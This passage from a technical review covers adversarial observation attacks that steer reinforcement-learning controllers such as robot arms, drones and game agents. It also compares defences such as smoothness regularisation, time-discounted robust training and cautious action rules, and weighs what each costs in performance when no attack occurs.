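|---|---|---|---|---|
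| Its coordinates | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| An image of the grid | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.92 |

When the agent saw images and had no robust training, the two attackers without access to its network achieved little, because they had to choose a value for every pixel. PA-AD still had almost full control. A designer who tested a game-playing agent only with attackers that cannot see its network might therefore credit a defence with resistance that any agent would show. Time-discounted training reduced PA-AD's reward on images from 0.92 to 0.58, which is some evidence that steadiness helps there too.

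### Steering safe controllers towards danger

An attacker can succeed against a robot with separate safety rules without ruining its task, so these robots provide a check on the results from the robot arms. In a driving simulator, the attack by Fan and colleagues, which learns from recordings of safe behaviour, raised the average safety cost from 0.01 to 11.93 but reduced the return only from 256.5 to 246.7.

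They tested defences on three of the circling and running tasks from the study by Liu and colleagues, with controllers from that study. The table gives the average safety cost per episode at a budget of 0.10, so lower numbers are again better:

| Training | Car, circling | Drone, circling | Drone, running |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Against an attacker who raises reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
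| Against an attacker who raises safety cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| With random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Smoothness penalty, version 1 | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothness penalty, version 2 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Smoothness penalty, version 3 | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

Fan and colleagues excluded one of the nine controllers with a smoothness penalty because it earned almost no return even without an attack. The other eight all had a lower safety cost than the undefended controller on the same task. Training under attack helped on the car, gave mixed results on the circling drone and made the running drone worse. These results agree with the ranking from the robot arms, although the robots and the attack were different.

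The controllers in the third row had trained against an attacker with the same aim as the new one, which was to raise the safety cost, yet they still incurred costs of 65.1, 43.2 and 108.2. Training against the right aim was not enough, so much of the weakness must lie in how training searched for attacks. On the circling car, the defences based on attacks or noise reduced the cost under random noise from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, so they had learned to resist random noise but not this attack.

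Part of the smoothness penalty's advantage may again come from a weak attacker. The attack calculates false observations for its own stand-in policy and relies on the victim reacting in a similar way. When Fan and colleagues let the attack use the real network of the best-protected car, the safety cost rose from 0.8 to 7.5, still far below the undefended car's 96.8.

Caution can also look like resistance to false observations. A drone that flies slowly has to make a large error before it breaks a speed limit, and the smoothness penalties lowered the running drone's clean return. Fan and colleagues also attacked cars that had been trained with another safe-training method and drove more slowly than usual. Although these cars had no defence against false observations, they incurred no safety cost at attack budgets up to 0.10. At 0.20 their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary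 car. Some of the benefit in the table could therefore come from a wider safety margin rather than steadier actions, and that margin would not hinder an attacker whose aim was unrelated to speed.

Each entry in the table describes one trained controller, so the exact order of the three smoothness penalties means little. In 40 of 54 tests, an attacker that had learned only from recordings of undefended controllers did more damage to defended ones than random noise did. Keeping a robust controller's recordings secret therefore doesn't protect it if recordings of other safe controllers for the same task are available.

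The attack also worked on a small wheeled robot that had no robust training. A network compressed each of the robot's camera images into 128 numbers, and the attacker altered those numbers and the measured speed and turning rate. At a budget of 0.1, the robot left its track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of five under random noise. The attacker had to break into the robot's software to change these inputs, which is harder than placing a misleading object in front of the camera.

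*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) describes an attack that falsifies the observations of only some agents in a team. The attack first chooses harmful target actions for those agents, assuming the rest of the team will try to compensate, then searches for false observations that bring each agent's action close to its target. In a simulated task in which six agents controlled a robotic hand, attacking three of them raised the safety cost from 0 to 21.4 for one training method, while the team's reward rose slightly, from 618.7 to 626.6.

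Zhu and colleagues attacked teams trained for safety but did not compare defences against false observations. They propose smoothness regularisation as a next step, and their theory suggests it could help. In that theory, the extra safety cost from one attacked step has an upper limit proportional to $m^2\varepsilon L$, where $m$ is the number of attacked agents and $L$ measures how sharply the agents' policies can react to a small change in observation. Halving $L$ would halve that limit, but doubling the number of attacked agents would quadruple it, so a team might need much steadier policies than a single robot to get the same protection.

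## What resistance to steering costs when nobody attacks

The arm that SA-PPO trained to open a drawer resisted every attempt to make it close the drawer, but without an attack it earned less than half the return of an ordinary arm. The designer takes that loss even if no attacker ever appears. A better method could remove the loss if it comes from crude training, but if some of it is inherent, the designer has to decide how much return to give up for protection.

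### A case where caution has to cost something

The three-state example in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues is small enough to calculate exactly how much return an agent loses by resisting steering when nobody attacks. The states form a ring, and at each step the agent either stays or moves to the next state. It earns a reward of 1 only for moving out of the first state or staying in either of the other two. The best ordinary policy leaves the first state at once and then stays put, so it earns a reward at every step. At a discount factor of 0.99, its return is $1/(1-0.99)=100$.

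The attacker may report any state as any other. It reports the first state as the second, and the other two as the first. The agent then makes the wrong choice every time, and its return falls to 0.

An agent that ignores its observations and picks each action by coin toss earns 50 from any state, with or without an attack. One that always stays earns 100 from the second or third state and 0 from the first. No policy does best from every state under attack, because an agent can guarantee 100 from the second state only by staying whatever it observes, and then it can never leave the first. Zhang and colleagues use this example to prove that a best policy under attack does not always exist.

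An attacker who reports the same state at every step makes an agent without memory behave as if it ignored its observations. The agent therefore can't guarantee a higher return than the best agent that does ignore them. The best such agent moves on from the first state in about one step out of ten and earns about 61, whether or not anyone attacks. The guarantee therefore lowers clean return by about 39 points.

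In this example, the loss is unavoidable only for an agent that acts on its current observation alone, as most of the robustly trained agents tested so far do. If an agent has memory and knows it starts in the first state, it can move once, then stay forever regardless of what it observes, and earn the full 100.

### When the best action stays the same

The opposite case comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who introduced CAR-DQN in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-Learning with Bellman Infinity-Error*. They assume that the best action in the true state is also the best action at every observation the attacker may show:

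$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\quad\text{for every }\hat s\in B(s),$$

where $Q^*$ is the Q-value under the best ordinary policy. They call this the consistency assumption. The three-state example violates it, because the attacker can report a state that calls for staying as one that calls for moving.

Where the assumption holds, an agent that knows $Q^*$ exactly takes the same action with and without an attack. The best ordinary policy is then also the best policy under attack, so resistance doesn't reduce clean return. Li, Zhang and colleagues are concerned with return, but the argument also covers steering if each state has a single best action, because the attacker then can't change any of the agent's actions.

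Ordinary DQN agents are still easy to attack because they only approximate $Q^*$. Standard training makes the average error small but can leave large errors at a few observations, and an attacker looks for those errors. CAR-DQN therefore trains the agent to reduce an approximation of the largest error within the perturbation set. SA-DQN's results on Pong also fit the theory. Changing each pixel by 1/255 cannot move the ball, so it shouldn't change the best action. The agent won every game, and all its actions were certified.

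The assumption fails near any boundary between states that call for different actions. If a robot should pass an obstacle on the left from one position and on the right from another, somewhere between them a tiny error in the reported position changes which action appears best. With a smaller attack budget, fewer states are close enough to a boundary for this to happen, so the assumption is more plausible for a game with a budget of 1/255 than for a robot arm whose readings may each be off by 0.3 standard deviations.

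Exact consistency is also unrealistic for an arm, because the best force usually varies a little with position. The best forces for nearby observations could still be nearly the same, in which case steadiness would reduce performance only slightly, but this has to be measured for each task.

Ties between actions, such as the car's choice between two equally good roads, are a different problem. To stop an attacker from choosing the road, the agent has to break ties the same way at every permitted observation. This doesn't lower its return, but training it to maximize reward doesn't teach it to do this.

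### What the robot arms gave up

The first experiments with smoothness regularisation suggested that it might not lower returns when there is no attack. Zhang and colleagues' walker scored 4,620 with ordinary PPO, and their two SA-PPO walkers scored 4,912 and 4,487. The humanoid scored over 1,000 points more with the penalty than without it. Zhang and colleagues also added the penalty to DDPG, the algorithm for deterministic continuous actions. With convex relaxation, the clean return rose from 1,870 to 4,540 for the walker and from 1,487 to 2,254 for the ant, but fell from 3,302 to 3,128 for the hopper. Returns varied a lot between episodes, but the penalty may have helped these agents learn.

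The robot-arm tasks had a larger budget and were harder. The next table gives the total clean return that Yamabe and colleagues report across their ten Meta-World tasks, including results for time-discounted robust training (TDRT), their own version of smoothness regularisation. The training times are for one of the two window tasks, with about three million steps on the same type of graphics processor.

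| Training | Clean return, ten tasks | Share of ordinary PPO's | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 45,454 | 100% | 2.2 hours |
| ATLA | 45,429 | 100% | 7.8 hours |
| Regret-based | 43,118 | 95% | 4.9 hours |
| TDRT | 42,442 | 93% | 4.5 hours |
| PA-ATLA | 40,822 | 90% | 8.0 hours |
| SA-PPO | 35,096 | 77% | 3.8 hours |
| WocaR | 34,671 | 76% | 6.0 hours |

ATLA lost no clean return, but arms trained with it were almost as easy to steer as undefended ones, so this result doesn't show that a policy can resist steering without losing clean return. ATLA also took more than three times as long to train as ordinary PPO, because it also trains an attacker. WocaR had the worst trade-off against these attacks, since it lost as much clean return as SA-PPO and prevented less steering.

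SA-PPO's loss of clean return varied widely between tasks. The arms trained to open a drawer, lock a door and unlock a door each lost about half of their clean return, and together they account for two thirds of the total loss. The arm trained to open a window kept 97 percent of its clean return, and none of the attacks tested on it did much better than random noise.

The same penalty can therefore barely reduce the return on one task and halve it on another. Some of this difference may be luck, because each figure comes from a single trained arm. But the difference would also follow from the consistency assumption if some tasks contain more states where a small error in the readings calls for a different movement.

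### Protecting the early steps most

TDRT tries to reduce the performance lost when nobody attacks by penalising unsteady actions less as an episode goes on. It trains as SA-PPO does, with two additions. It records the time step $t$ at which each state $s_t$ occurs while the policy controls the arm, and it multiplies the upper bound that convex relaxation gives for that state's divergence by $\gamma^t$ before adding it to the penalty. At a discount factor of 0.99, the weight $\gamma^t$ falls to a half after 69 steps and to about 5 percent after 300. During network updates, the algorithm treats the action at the true observation as fixed, so the penalty only moves the response to false observations towards the normal action. The published pseudocode adds the penalty to a quantity that training maximises, which would reward unsteadiness, but this looks like a misprint because the stated objective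 has the correct sign.

The policy doesn't receive the time step as an input, so a state that occurs both early and late benefits from the heavier early penalty whenever the arm reaches it. Only states that the arm normally reaches late get weak protection.

The weights come from Theorem 6.1, which bounds the attacker's gain by a sum that gives early steps the most weight. The theorem holds for any bounded attacker reward, including the negative of the victim's own, so the same weighted sum also bounds how much an untargeted attacker can reduce the victim's return. Yamabe and colleagues, however, describe the importance of early steps as an insight unique to defending against targeted attacks.

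Their own experiments with walking robots support this. TDRT and SA-PPO gave similar protection against attacks meant to lower the return, and TDRT again kept more of the return earned without an attack. Without an attack, the half-cheetah's return was 3,680 with ordinary PPO, 2,963 with SA-PPO and 3,577 with TDRT. Under the best attack, the returns were 160, 2,826 and 2,981, respectively.

A more serious problem is that the weights assume an attacker who values early success more than late success. The theorem discounts the attacker's reward by $\gamma^t$, but the experiments add up the attacker's reward over an episode without any discount. Someone who wants a drawer closed may not mind waiting. For an episode of $T$ steps without discounting, the same kind of proof gives

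$$\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{adv}}}{T}\right)^2 \le 2\bar R_{\text{adv}}^2 \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{T-t}{T}\,k_t,$$

where $\Delta J_{\text{adv}}$ is now the undiscounted gain over the episode and $k_t$ is the average divergence at step $t$ in the states the victim reaches without an attack. Early steps still count most, because their effects last longest, but the weight falls in a straight line. Halfway through a 500-step episode it is still 50 percent, compared with 8 percent for $0.99^{250}$. A patient attacker therefore has more to gain from late steps than TDRT allows for.

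### How much of the saving is real

Yamabe and colleagues report that TDRT improves clean return over SA-PPO by 28.2 percent with comparable resistance. This is the mean of ten percentages, including two very large ones, 96.5 percent for the arm that opens a drawer and 82.5 percent for the arm that locks a door. The median improvement is about 13 percent, and the sum of the ten returns is 21 percent higher.

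Without an attack, SA-PPO's arm earned 2,017 for locking the door, while TDRT's earned 3,680, close to ordinary PPO's 3,845. The best attacks on SA-PPO and TDRT got similarly low scores for unlocking it, so TDRT earned more without being easier to steer. On the drawer, TDRT also kept its clean return, but it did not stop the attacker at all.

The drawer task shows how abruptly resistance and clean return can change. In these tests the attacker wanted to close the drawer, for which an arm trained to do so scores 4,868:

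| Penalty strength | SA-PPO, clean return | SA-PPO, attacker's reward | TDRT, clean return | TDRT, attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4,709 | 4,792 | 4,610 | 4,660 |
| 0.1 | 4,129 | 4,809 | 4,398 | 4,592 |
| 0.2 | 2,183 | 5 | 4,442 | 4,890 |
| 0.3 (standard) | 2,156 | 4 | 4,237 | 4,860 |
| 0.5 | 1,952 | 4 | 4,184 | 4,592 |

At a strength of 0.1, SA-PPO's arm could still open the drawer well, but the attacker had complete control. At 0.2, the attacker had no control, but the arm had lost about half of its clean return. The attacker could fully steer TDRT's arm at every strength tested.

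The fading penalty may explain this. At a discount factor of 0.99, even the heaviest penalty of 0.5 falls below 0.1 after about 160 steps, and a constant 0.1 was too weak for SA-PPO on this task. If the arm reaches the states that matter for closing the drawer mainly after that point, every penalty in the table would be too weak by then to protect them. Yamabe and colleagues did not test when in the episode the attack succeeds, so this explanation is a guess. A simple way to check it would be to give the late steps more weight.

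SA-PPO's columns don't settle whether an arm can both open the drawer well and resist being steered into closing it. No strength between 0.1 and 0.2 was tried, and a single run at each setting can't distinguish a true conflict from training that went badly. SA-PPO's arm scored only 3 for closing the drawer under random noise, compared with 1,069 for the ordinary arm. It had evidently learned quite different behaviour, and may have been hard to steer partly because it did so little with the drawer. A different training method, or an arm with memory, might do better.

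The handle task, in which the attacker tried to make the arm press a handle it had learned to pull, raises a further doubt. The published summary gives 1,928 as the best attack's score against TDRT, but the full results for the same arm list 4,067 for the ordinary learned attacker. An arm trained to press the handle scores 4,546, so the higher figure would mean that TDRT failed here too. The highest score against SA-PPO was 1,888. If we take the highest individual score on every task, the best attacks average 1,500 against TDRT, about twice the 765 against SA-PPO. With 1,928 for the handle, the TDRT average is still higher, at 1,286.

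TDRT did much better on the other eight tasks. The best attacks averaged about the same against both methods, 759 against TDRT and 720 against SA-PPO, but TDRT's clean return was only 7 percent below ordinary PPO's, while SA-PPO's was 18 percent below. This is the strongest evidence that much of SA-PPO's loss in clean return is avoidable.

An equal penalty strength does not make the comparison equal, though. Over a 500-step episode at a discount factor of 0.99, the average weight in TDRT is about a fifth, so a strength of 0.3 applies as much total penalty as a constant 0.06 would. SA-PPO might simply have been set too high. Two of the tasks tested at several strengths help to check this:

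- On the arm that closes the drawer, TDRT at a strength of 0.2 earned 4,843 and held the attacker to 394. SA-PPO had to go up to 0.3 to hold the attacker to 403, and earned 4,161.
- On the arm that opens the window, both methods held the attacker to about 485 at a strength of 0.3, and their clean returns differed by only 1 percent.

Fading the penalty therefore did better than a lighter constant penalty on the drawer task. On the window task, the penalty hardly reduced performance in the absence of an attack, so there was little to gain by fading it.

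Yamabe and colleagues also tested TDRT against an attack that does not lower the victim's return. They stopped training three walking robots early, so that each moved at a moderate pace, and the attacker tried to increase the robot's own reward by making it run faster. The best attack raised the ant's return by 1,654 with ordinary PPO and by 481 with TDRT. For the half-cheetah the gains were 1,845 and 636, and for the hopper 1,793 and 880. A steady policy thus gave some protection against an attack that a defence based on return would not address, because the attack raises return. Since the robots were undertrained, their returns without an attack are little evidence of how much performance TDRT sacrifices.

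### Adjusting the attack to what the agent can handle

Other work from 2026 tries to reduce the drawbacks of training under attack. An agent may never learn its task if the attacks are too strong, but it learns nothing from attacks that are too weak. The harm from bad observations also depends on the situation, since a robot can tolerate them in an open field but not while crossing a narrow bridge.

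*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* therefore changes the size of the attack from state to state. Let $Q_{\text{clean}}$ be the best return available from a state and action with no attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best available under the worst attack. The training attack must leave the agent able to earn at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{clean}}-Q_{\text{worst}}),$$

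where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If the two values are 100 and 20 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the attack must leave a return of 68 within reach.

Nobody knows these best returns for a simulated robot, so the method estimates them with networks based on a slightly older copy of the agent. At each step it compares 40 attack sizes and finds the largest that meets the limit. It then draws a size at random, usually smaller than that one, and uses a standard gradient attack to set the direction.

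A higher $\alpha$ makes the agent less likely to sacrifice clean return for a better worst case. Roughly, the agent learns to choose a safer action if it gains more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ points in the worst case for every point of clean return it gives up. This threshold is 1.5 points at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 9 points at $\alpha = 0.9$.

In the experiments, a half-cheetah that could already run was trained further under attack. Agents trained at one fixed attack size did well mainly at that size. Training with randomly chosen sizes gave broader resistance, but training with $\alpha=0.6$ gave higher returns with and without an attack. Each setting had only three training runs, all on one robot, and every attack was designed to lower the return.

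It is doubtful that this would help against steering. An attack that sends a car along an equally good road leaves the car able to earn its full return, so the attack satisfies the limit at any $\alpha$. But the training would not search for such an attack, because its gradient points toward actions that lower the return.

### Paying at the moment of decision

An agent can also keep its training unchanged and be more cautious when it acts. It then chooses actions as DP-DQN does, for the worst case among the states it might really be in. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* measures how much this rule reduces performance when there is no attacker.

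On a five-by-five grid with a prize and a bomb, ordinary Q-learning averaged a return of 7.35 without an attack, while the cautious agent averaged −687. The cautious agent avoided the bomb so strongly that about 70 percent of its episodes ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. Its information left between three and four possible cells on average, which was too uncertain for it to commit to a course near the bomb. In 268 of 500 training runs, its return was lower without an attack than under any of 21 learned attackers.

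The agent's learned values were usable, and the loss came from its cautious choice of action. When it applied the ordinary rule to the same values, its median return without an attack was 7.09.

In a version of the grid with continuous positions, the cautious agent lost much less. It earned 3.67 without an attack, compared with 4.08 for the ordinary agent. Against attackers that searched for weaknesses in each agent's own rule, it earned 1.98 and the ordinary agent earned −20.75. This result depended on memory. A cautious agent that considered only the current observation earned −0.55 without an attack and even less than the ordinary agent when attacked. An agent that remembers past observations and actions can rule out many of the states it would otherwise have to guard against, much as memory removes the loss in the three-state example.

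On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the cautious rule did not reduce clean return, and both agents reached the maximum of 500. The rule also worked on an ordinary agent without further training. With random noise in its observations, that agent earned 291 using the ordinary rule and 500 using the cautious one. The cautious rule made each decision take about 34 times as long, though still only about a thousandth of a second. The agent also needed an exact model of the cart's physics to track its possible states.

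The paper suggests applying the cautious rule only when many states remain possible or when the best actions have nearly equal values, but does not test this. All of its attackers aimed to lower the return or make the pole fall. The cautious rule also ranks actions by the victim's own reward, so it does not favour resisting an attack that does not reduce the return.
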